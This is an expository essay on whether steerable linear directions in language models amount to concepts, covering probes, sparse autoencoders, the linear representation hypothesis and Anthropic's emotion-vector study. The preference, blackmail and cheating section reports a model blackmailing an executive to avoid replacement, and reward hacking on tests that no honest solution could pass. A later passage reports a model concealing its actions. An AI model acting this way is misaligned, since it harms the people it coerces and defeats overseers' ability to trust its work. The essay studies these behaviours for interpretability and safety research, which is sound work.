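# Does a Steerable Linear Direction Mean That a Language Model Has a Concept?

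## Linear directions, steering and what is being asked

Interpretability research studies how the internal workings of a neural network produce its outputs. Much of the recent work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, looks for directions, which are patterns in a model's internal numbers that correlate with honesty, deception, fear or the pursuit of a goal. Researchers can measure how strongly such a pattern is present while the model runs, and they can add more of it or take it away and watch the output change. When this works, researchers often write that the model "represents" honesty or deception. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes for one thing to represent another, and it is not obvious that a measurement and a change in behaviour are enough.

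### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It works in layers, and at each layer and token position it computes a list of numbers called the activation. Northeastern University's *Week 2*, a course page on steering, gives the typical length of this list as 768 to 12,288 numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of graph paper, three fix a point in a room, and four thousand fix a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture this activation space, but lengths and angles can be calculated in it just as they can in two or three dimensions. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its prediction errors, and no engineer decides what the numbers in an activation stand for.

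In a transformer, the design that modern language models share, the activation at a position starts as a vector for the token itself. Each layer then adds the result of its computation to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. In the course page's simplified notation, x₁ = x₀ + attention(x₀) + MLP(x₀), where attention brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, information from an early layer can remain there in a late one. A researcher can also add a vector from outside, which changes the stream by the same operation the layers use.

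### Finding, reading, steering and ablating

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each, and the model processes six passages. In three, one person deceives another, and the activations at the last token are (2, 4), (5, 4) and (8, 4). In the other three, everyone is honest, and the activations at the last token are (−1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0).

We can find a direction by subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other. The deceptive passages average (5, 4) and the honest ones (2, 0), so the difference-in-means vector is (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing by the length gives a unit vector, which has length one, v = (0.6, 0.8). "Direction" here always means a unit vector.

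Reading with v means projecting an activation h onto v by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the products, which gives h·v. For (5, 4) the projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and for (2, 0) it is 1.2. A cut-off halfway between these two values, at 3.7, sorts all six passages correctly, since the deceptive ones project to 4.4, 6.2 and 8.0 and the honest ones to −0.6, 1.2 and 3.0.

Steering replaces h with h + αv, where the researcher picks the number α. With α = 5, the honest activation (2, 0) becomes (5, 4), which is the average deceptive activation. The later layers compute the rest of the output from this new activation, although the input text is still honest. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. The formula doesn't limit the size of α. With α = 50, the same honest activation becomes (32, 40), which is far from any activation the six passages produced,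 and the data don't show how later layers would treat such a point.

Ablation removes an activation's component along v, replacing h with h − (h·v)v. The deceptive activation (5, 4) loses 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.72, 4.96) and ends at (1.28, −0.96). The honest activation (2, 0) loses (0.72, 0.96) and ends at the same point, so later layers receive the same activation in both cases. Its projection onto v is zero, while the honest average is 1.2, so ablating a "deception direction" does not set that coordinate to its honest value.

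Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran both tests on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, using a direction that predicted which way the model's response would go. Adding the direction raised the behaviour from 0% of responses to 86%. Ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of equal size changed nothing. This control matters because a large enough push in any direction might disturb a model.

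The toy example uses one vector for everything, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a vector for reading and a vector for steering are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as a list of the same length. For example, suppose a change of units doubles the first number of every activation. The difference-in-means vector (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), but weights of (3, 4) used to read the property must become (1.5, 4) to keep the readings the same, so the two vectors no longer point the same way. Yao and colleagues' main case is a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who added a difference-in-means vector at its full length, where length affects the result, and in a separate test projected it out, where only its direction counts. Both operations are legitimate, but a further argument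 is needed to conclude that their success is evidence about the same thing. It therefore helps to name the two kinds of vector separately. A reading vector is one whose projection lets an observer tell whether a property is present, and a writing vector is one that, when added, makes the model express the property or its name.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. A linear probe with weights w and offset b returns "yes" when w·h + b is above zero. The direction of w often differs from the difference-in-means direction. On data that a straight line can separate, logistic regression, the standard training method, tends towards the line with the widest margin. For the six passages, that is the horizontal line at height 2, so the probe's direction is (0, 1), about 37 degrees away from v. The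 probe may well classify passages more accurately than v does. For example, an honest passage at (7, 0) would project onto v at 4.2, on the wrong side of the cut-off, but the probe would still classify it correctly.

(0, 1) may not be the right direction to steer along, however. Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe almost the same case in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose that the property really lies along (3, 4), and that the sideways spread comes from another feature that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression then tilts the probe away from the property to avoid interference from the other feature. They tested this idea in the language model LLaMA-2-13B, using statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Logistic-regression probes and difference-in-means vectors from these statements were about equally accurate on new claims about what Spanish words mean. Marks and Tegmark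 then added each vector to the activations for false translation claims, to see whether the model would label them true. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means the model is as confident in the false claims as it is in true ones, the logistic-regression vector scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means vector 0.77, even though the two were about equally accurate as classifiers.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without labels. A researcher trains a second network to rebuild each activation from a few active parts from a large set, for instance 16,384 parts for an activation of 768 numbers. Each part has a direction, called an SAE feature, which a person names afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. The set can have more parts than the activation has dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for many directions at nearly right angles, and few of them are active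 on any one text. A researcher can use an SAE feature to read and steer a model, just as with a difference-in-means vector.

### The linear representation hypothesis

These methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with cats: different cats all produce activations with large projections onto directions for "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so they cluster in one region. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when researchers noticed that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as that between the vectors for "man" and "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, against two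 in 2022, and complain that many of them assume the hypothesis without testing it. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

Lee and colleagues' counterexamples include days of the week and months, which models arrange in a circle; numbers in addition problems, which lie on a spiral; and token position in one recurrent network, which forms concentric shells. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) therefore treats activations as sums of nearly perpendicular shapes, only some of which are straight rays.

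The best-known formal version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They separate three meanings of "linear". A concept might correspond to a one-dimensional subspace that contains all the differences like "queen" minus "king". It might instead be something that a linear probe can measure, or something that a researcher can change by adding a vector, without changing other concepts. They then show when these three meanings coincide.

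A concept, in their sense, is a factor that can vary while everything else stays fixed. Counterfactual word pairs such as king/queen and man/woman define the male-to-female concept, and pairs such as king/roi define English-to-French. In its last layer, a model represents the context as a vector λ and each word w as a vector γ(w), and the probability of w is proportional to exp(λ·γ(w)). Suppose that for every male/female pair, the female word's vector minus the male word's is a positive multiple of one vector g. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is then a positive multiple of λ·g. So the vector g that the word pairs share also works as a probe on contexts.

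For steering, Park and colleagues define a second vector on the context side, from pairs such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding this vector raises the odds of the female word without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is French or English. The word-side and context-side vectors generally differ. They coincide under a particular way of measuring angles, which the paper calls the causal inner product and which makes independently variable concepts perpendicular. Training alone does not determine how angles should be measured, so this choice requires an extra assumption.

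In LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, 26 of 27 concepts behaved as the theory requires: their word pairs lined up far better than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. Steering also worked. The most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding a modest amount of the male-to-female vector changed it to "queen", and adding twice that amount pushed "king" out of the top five.

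This does not help much with honesty or deception, for two reasons. First, the theorems concern the last layer, whereas Lee and colleagues find that probing and steering usually work best in the middle of a model. Second, the theorems require a concept to have word pairs, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that truthfulness does not correspond to any particular pairs of tokens. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, but it too concerns the last layer. For the directions that matter most to safety, nobody has proved that the reading vector and the writing vector represent the same concept.

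### Vehicle and content

Suppose that a direction represents deception. An activation with a large component along that direction is then the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing. Deception is the content, what that state represents. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the coastline is the content.

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both the vehicle and the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the philosophy of interpretability, collects examples from two of the field's founding papers. Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. They also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues gave the colour red as an example of a feature and elsewhere called features directions.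 The ambiguity does harm when someone finds a vehicle, calls it "the deception feature", and assumes from the name that its content is deception.

A model trained on the board game Othello shows that the two questions are separate. Lee and colleagues recount that probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes on the same model for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. The model had carried information about the board all along, but researchers had guessed its content wrongly. If the black-or-white probes had done a little better, nobody might have looked further. Philosophers call an account of why a given vehicle has one content rather than another a theory of content, and such theories disagree over whether information, use, inferential links or something else determines the content.

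### Three claims in one word

"The model represents deception" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is different.

It can mean that the model has the concept of deception, which is a general capacity, for example to distinguish deception from honest mistakes or to work out what follows from someone's having been deceived. A model can have this capacity whether or not anyone is deceiving anyone at the moment.

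It can mean that the model represents that something is deceptive, for example that a supplier's email in its input is misleading. The content is then a whole proposition, which can be false. If the email was honest, the model has misrepresented it, which is different from correctly representing something else, such as the email's pushy tone.

It can also mean that the model itself is deceiving somebody. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the standard philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Lying, on the usual view, is stating something that one does not believe. Deception therefore requires an intention, and lying requires a belief and the ability to make statements. Beliefs and intentions are propositional attitudes. Believing that the house is on fire and intending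 that it be on fire, for example, are different attitudes with the same content. Williams and colleagues note that it is controversial whether language models have such attitudes at all. Proving that a model had the concept of deception would not settle that controversy.

The claims are also independent in practice. A model summarising a spy novel may have the concept of deception and correctly represent that the double agent is deceiving his handler, without deceiving anyone itself. Conversely, a small child who breaks a cup and points at the cat is trying to produce a false belief, but may not have the concept of deception or any thought of the form "this is deceptive".

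*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes getting an honesty direction by instructing a model to be honest on some inputs and to lie on others, then subtracting the activations. One set contains instructions about lying, which relate to honesty. The replies in that set are also supposed to be false, and the model may represent that they are. If the model has intentions, those may differ between the sets too, although a speaker who says false things at the listener's own request is hardly deceiving that listener. The subtraction mixes all these differences together. Steering with the result may well make answers more truthful, but it would do so whether the direction captured the instructions, the falsity of the replies or the model's intentions.

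Some researchers do distinguish between these claims. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) says that its "emotion vectors" track whichever emotion concept is relevant at a given point in the text. It adds that the vectors do not by themselves persistently track any one character's emotional state, and do not imply that the model feels anything.

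### The question

Wehner and colleagues express a common view when they write that seeing a steered representation have its expected effect can make researchers more confident that they have found the right one. A case in Marks and Tegmark's data shows why it is hard to say how much more confident they should be. Marks and Tegmark made one difference-in-means vector from nonfactual text by comparing passages with likely endings to passages with unlikely ones. On the Spanish translation claims, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, a probe made from this text could distinguish true claims from false ones. Adding the vector also made LLaMA-2-13B treat false claims as true, with a score of 0.70, close to the 0.77 for the vector made from true and false statements about cities. Yet on data where true statements tend to be improbable, probes made from the likely/unlikely text did worse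 than chance. The success at reading and steering on the translation claims could therefore mean either that the vector overlapped with a real truth direction or that the model's answers relied on probability.

Lee and colleagues ask that any claim of linear representation name its model, layer, feature and data, and that it keep whether a feature is decodable apart from whether the model uses it. With those things fixed, the question can be put exactly. Take a model M, a layer l, a set of texts D, a property X and a direction v at that layer, and suppose that two things are true:

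- Decodability: across D, projection onto v predicts whether X is present.
- Steering effect: for some α, adding αv at layer l shifts M's outputs towards those that go with X.

Which further facts about M, its training or its surroundings would make v a representation of X, rather than something that only correlates with X or pushes outputs toward X? And would those facts show that M has the concept of X, that it represents that something is X, or that M is itself X?

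## The case that a steerable direction is the model's concept

The simplest answer is that decodability and a steering effect are already enough, provided that both hold up across many different contexts. Researchers rarely defend this view in so many words, but a good deal of interpretability work relies on it. For a direction v and a property X, the argument goes:

1. v is active when X is relevant, in contexts that otherwise have little in common.
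2. Adding or removing v changes the model's behaviour in the way that X would change it.
3. The best explanation of 1 and 2 is that v represents X in the model.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so it fails if some other explanation does equally well. Its strength is that it combines evidence from reading and steering. A direction that correlates with X might carry information that the model never uses, and steering addresses that doubt. Reading addresses the doubt that steering changes the model's activations in a way that no ordinary input does. If v both correlates with X and pushes outputs towards X, it has the causes and effects that we would expect a representation of X to have.

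### From correlation to representation

Most researchers treat intervention as the decisive evidence. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues argue in *Line of Sight* (2025) that to conclude that a model uses directions to represent concepts, one must "prove that the directions have effects on model outputs". They studied LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images. Linear probes could tell from its activations which of a thousand kinds of object a picture showed. The researchers then made 50 steering vectors, each by subtracting the mean activation for one kind of picture from the mean for another, and added them while the model processed a picture. The model's descriptions shifted towards the new kind of object but still depended on the original picture. For example, steering a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" produced a description of a picnic. This would be surprising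 if the vector only made the word "pizza" more likely.

They also tried vectors made from the objects' names instead of pictures. Earlier work had suggested that the model might use the same directions for both, but the name vectors steered no better than random ones, which shows that a plausible direction can fail the steering test.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and then confirming those hypotheses with interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, does not count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports this distrust of probes. It finds that the SAE features a probe weights most overlap only weakly with the features that most affect the model's output. Ablating the features that belonged to both groups flipped the output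 much more than ablating the same number of features that belonged only to the probe's group.

Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion from steering. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that moved activations along a line between joy and anger. Three raters who did not know which way the activations had been moved all agreed that the emotional tone had changed as intended. The paper concludes that the directions are "not merely correlated with affective content" but take part in generating emotion. However, steering towards anger mostly produced garbled profanity. This is consistent with a direction for anger, but a direction for swear words would have had the same effect.

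### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to support all parts of the argument in a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, for a total of 1,200 stories per emotion. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

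Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. The stories for every emotion covered the same 100 topics, so the subtraction should remove most of the effect of topic.

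The resulting vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found their principal components, the directions along which these activations varied most. They took enough components, u₁ to uₖ, to account for half of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector e, giving e − (e·u₁)u₁ − … − (e·uₖ)uₖ. Ablation applies the same operation to the model's activations instead of to the emotion vector. The main findings also held without this step.

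On a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. Messages that named no emotion also activated the vectors. One about a daughter's first steps activated "happy", and one about an intruder and a dying phone activated "afraid".

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors only responded to words that tend to occur near "happy" or "afraid" by writing prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports having taken a certain dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. In another version, the user feels great, has no more pain and wants help getting more Tylenol. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made no systematic difference in the early layers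 at the number itself, but in late layers the "terrified" vector became more active. Large numbers are not frightening in general, so the model must have combined the number with the drug.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

The next experiments tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used in chess to rank players by their results against each other. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. They also measured the activation of each emotion vector while the model read each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo score at 0.71, and activation of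 the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

To test steering, Sofroniew and colleagues added a vector while the model read half of the activities. The added vector was half as long as an average activation, which is a large change. The "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. In chess, a player who is 212 points ahead should score about 77%, and one who is 303 points behind about 15%. Across the 35 vectors tested, the correlation between a vector's activation and the Elo scores predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85).

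The model would not need 35 concepts to produce this impressive agreement between reading and steering. Suppose it had only one relevant direction, for good versus bad, and each emotion vector contained a different amount of it. A vector with a lot of "good" in it would be more active on activities that the model prefers, and adding it would make any activity more attractive, while a vector with a lot of "bad" in it would do the opposite. We would then see a high correlation across all 35 vectors even if the model had no separate concepts of bliss and hostility. This is a serious possibility because the vectors' first principal component, which accounts for 26% of the variance among them, correlates at 0.81 with how pleasant people rate the emotions.

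Pleasantness does not explain the results on blackmail, however. In this test the model played Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails and learns that another system will soon replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the finished model recognises the situation as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The steering vectors here were only 5% as long as an average activation:

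| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer, so the unpleasantness of an emotion alone cannot explain the blackmail. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but adding a lot led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it. Steering away from "nervous" also made blackmail more common, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. A single direction for good versus bad would not produce this pattern.

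Sofroniew and colleagues found similar effects on reward hacking, which means passing a test by a trick that defeats its purpose. They gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The same change for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. One task was to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. With the "desperate" vector added, the model detected that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced and used a formula that would give wrong sums for many other lists. Its reasoning showed no sign of desperation. When they steered the model away from "calm" instead, it also cheated, but with outbursts in capital letters.

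The model cheated while its writing stayed composed, which is useful evidence that the vector affects more than wording. Adding the vector makes words such as "desperate" and "urgent" more likely, but if that were its only effect, we would expect the wording to change before the choice of solution did.

Steering also affects models other than Claude. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that nine small models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, all responded in the expected direction. The measured changes in emotion activation ranged from under 20 to over 7,000 at similar steering strengths. Most of this range came from differences in how unevenly the models' activations are spread, so the size of the change is a poor measure of how strongly a model represents an emotion.

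### A concept without a lasting emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour. They use the term "functional emotions" for the resulting behaviour, which resembles that of a person under the influence of an emotion. But the vectors track the emotion relevant at the current token, whoever has it, rather than a lasting state of the assistant.

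The researchers tested whether any emotion vectors were specific to the assistant, using dialogues in which the two speakers had different emotions. The model had one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another, almost perpendicular set for the other speaker's emotion. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave nearly the same vectors.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which characters showed an emotion, hid it or had no occasion to express it. The probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues, so they did not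 conclude that it had found a lasting emotion. One might still exist in another form, since a transformer can use attention to look up earlier tokens as needed.

If the inference from steering is sound here, it shows that Claude has a concept of desperation and applies it to the current situation, but not that Claude is desperate, even when the vector makes it blackmail someone.

### Features as conceptual understanding

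*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, offers a reason to count a direction that passes these tests as a concept and not just a useful internal variable. It starts from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections. Someone with a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge can connect its name, a photograph of it and the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark" to the same thing. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls this ability "same-tracking". According to Beckmann and Queloz, a feature gives a model this ability when it brings many presentations of a thing under a single direction, and they call this conceptual understanding.

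They also explain why training would produce such features. Many different descriptions of the bridge are followed by similar text, so a model that treats them all as descriptions of one thing will predict better. It will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if and only if the distinction improves its predictions.

Their main example is an SAE feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also be active on all of these, so a Golden Gate Bridge feature must also be specific to that bridge. This one was, in that it reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was in the input, although it could be weakly active for similar things.

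Beckmann and Queloz then consider a sceptic who grants all of this but argues that any system that predicts text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. A variable could therefore correlate only with the bridge without being about the bridge. They reply that the feature also has effects. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. They conclude that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits".

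The experiment shows that researchers can change the model's behaviour by setting the feature to a strength that no ordinary input would produce, but not that the model itself uses the feature. To show that, they would need to show that at normal strengths the model gets questions about the bridge right because of the feature. The model's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge is also odd evidence that it has the concept, since people who have the concept do not usually believe that they are the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the mistake may even help their case, because concepts can be applied wrongly. But that requires a standard of correct use, which they derive from training and not from steering.

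The Othello model from the previous section supports them better. Researchers changed the model's internal representation of the stones on the board, and it switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Which moves become legal depends on the other stones and the rules of the game, so simply pushing the model towards a particular output could not produce this result. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also relies on this case. It treats a state as a representation if the state carries information that the wider system uses to behave robustly, and if the state itself plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

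Beckmann and Queloz also caution that language models run many mechanisms of very different quality in parallel. For example, researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether a syllogism is valid, but other mechanisms that respond to the syllogism's content often outweigh it, so models tend to reject valid arguments with absurd premises. A model can therefore have a good feature for X and still produce most of its X-related behaviour through other mechanisms.

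### Would a close correlate pass?

Suppose a model has a direction y for danger but none for fear. Researchers looking for fear collect equal numbers of stories about people who are frightened and people who are not. Danger is present in 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and it moves the activation one unit along y. All other differences between the groups average out. The difference-in-means vector is then 0.9y − 0.1y = 0.8y, which points in the direction for danger, although the researchers will label it "fear". It will classify 90% of new stories correctly. Adding it will make the model write as if there were danger, and characters in danger hide, run away and call for help, as frightened ones do. If the model also has a direction x for fear, and fear moves the activation one unit along x, the vector will be x + 0.8y. Steering with this mixture will work whether the effect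 comes from x or from y.

The usual controls do not solve this problem. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compares steering with pleasant and unpleasant feelings to steering with random directions of the same length. This tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect, but a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to both fear and danger, so the comparison cannot distinguish between them. Removing the components of neutral text does not help much either. Sofroniew and colleagues instructed the model to avoid emotionally charged topics entirely in the neutral dialogues, so danger would hardly have varied in them.

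In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static word embeddings to test how much of the reading evidence for emotion vectors something simpler than a concept could explain. Static embeddings give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz took 709 stories about twelve emotions, which another model had written under Sofroniew and colleagues' instructions, and represented each story by the average of its word vectors, which also discards word order. Directions made from these averages still identified the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Given a story about one emotion and a story about another, they ranked the two correctly 84 to 88% of the time.

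Banning emotion words from the stories therefore does less than it seems to rule out an explanation based on which words occur together. One of Sofroniew and colleagues' sample stories for "desperate" is about a man who has lost his job, whose wife has left him, and who faces arrest. The story doesn't contain the word "desperate", but it has many words that often occur near it. Barenholtz accepts, however, that averaged word vectors cannot explain the Tylenol test or the steering results.

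The case therefore depends heavily on the Tylenol test, which separates fear from vocabulary but not from danger. A higher dose is more dangerous, and fear is appropriate only because of that danger. In the version where the user feels great, nobody in the prompt is afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the "terrified" vector's activity there as the model's assessment of the situation, but a direction for danger would also fit that description.

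In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) raises a general objection to emotion vectors. The model may instead represent features of situations, such as how few options are left, how likely someone is to be watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors made from emotional stories will partly line up with these features, and steering will work wherever the emotion and the features occur together. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the settings may partly confound their vectors. Peiris replies that choosing different stories would not solve the problem, because any method that starts from human emotion categories will find whatever correlates with them.

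Some of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The "desperate" vector rose while the model attempted an impossible proof and fell when it settled on a trivial way out. The "satisfied" vector rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds it anomalous that a positive emotion accompanied a failure, but people are often satisfied with wrong proofs because satisfaction depends on whether they think they have succeeded. Desperate people also tend to calm down when they find a way out, so both explanations predict these results.

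Peiris also argues that if desperation were driving the reward hacking, the model's reasoning should have looked desperate. This is wrong too, since people can do desperate things calmly. Still, it exposes a weakness in the claim that steering changes behaviour "in the way that X would". Calm cheating counted as a success for the "desperate" vector, and frantic cheating would have counted too. The more kinds of behaviour we accept as typical of X, the less we learn from a successful steering experiment. Researchers could avoid this by specifying in advance which behaviours a desperation vector should and should not produce.

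The pattern of effects can be stronger evidence than any single effect. A direction for danger might explain why the "afraid" vector follows the dose, but it's much harder to find one simple alternative that explains why a little anger leads to blackmail and a lot leads to public exposure. This is the defender's best reply. It doesn't show that emotions are the right explanation, though, because a rival explanation such as Peiris's can match each vector to a different situation. That flexibility makes the rival as hard to refute as Peiris says the emotional explanation is.

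Steering, then, mainly shows that the direction has some causal effect. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that researchers can establish a representation's causal effect without settling what it means. To tell whether the direction represents fear or danger, we need contexts in which one occurs without the other. Marks and Tegmark's vector for likely text, for example, looked like a truth direction in both reading and steering, and only data in which true statements tended to be improbable revealed the difference. The argument therefore depends more on the contexts in its first premise than on the steering in its second. We can learn more from a few dozen documents about calm climbers on a cliff and people who panic at a harmless spider than from a thousand in which frightened people are in danger.

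Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence that the vectors do not simply register how bad the overall situation is. In conversations where the user's feelings differed from those one would expect in the assistant's reply, the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was only weakly correlated with their activity just before the reply (r = 0.11).

As a different test, Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where Claude Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic reported SAE features for concealment and strategic manipulation in these episodes, but did not report the emotion vectors. If the vectors were inactive, monitoring them would miss an important kind of misbehaviour. But their inactivity would not tell us what the "desperate" vector represents when it is active, since people can hide things without feeling much.

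Even ideal test cases may not completely separate desperation from the situation. Someone could feel desperate despite having an easy way out, but only if they believed there was none. A direction for "this character sees no good options left" would be active in nearly all the same stories as a direction for desperation, and would lead to much the same behaviour.

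## Informational accounts of what a direction represents

We need a theory of content to decide whether a direction represents fear or only the danger that usually comes with it, and the simplest theories start from correlation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and smoke about fire, although nobody intended either as a sign. In the simplest informational account, a state represents what it carries information about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern attempt to explain thought in this way to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe and to Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981).

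### What a probe measures

Under Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain, given the state and suitable background conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe looser definitions, in which the state only has to make p more probable, or in which information is defined in terms of entropy.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result. The mutual information between a state S and a property X is the amount by which knowing S reduces our uncertainty about X:

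I(S; X) = H(X) − H(X | S)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X | S) is the entropy that remains, on average, once we know S. If S and X are independent, the mutual information is zero. If X is present in half of all cases and we can always tell from S whether it is present, the mutual information is 1 bit.

A probe tests for mutual information because its only input is the activations. If it predicts a property X better than chance on new examples, the activations must carry information about X. If X is present in half the examples and the probe is right on 90% of them, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about X. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding drew this connection between probes and informational theories, and she makes carrying information about a property one of three criteria for representing it.

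A failed probe shows much less than a successful one. Linear probes had trouble telling black stones from white in the Othello model, but Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes that were small neural networks identified squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%.

A successful probe can also mislead, because it might recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the state of the board itself. Mutual information doesn't distinguish this case from a model that keeps track of the board, since the list of moves also carries information about the board. Activations cannot carry more information about the world than the text from which the model computed them, so if carrying information were enough for representation, the prompt would represent everything that the activations do. The projection onto one direction is a more interesting vehicle for representation,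 because it replaces thousands of numbers with one and loses most of the information in them.

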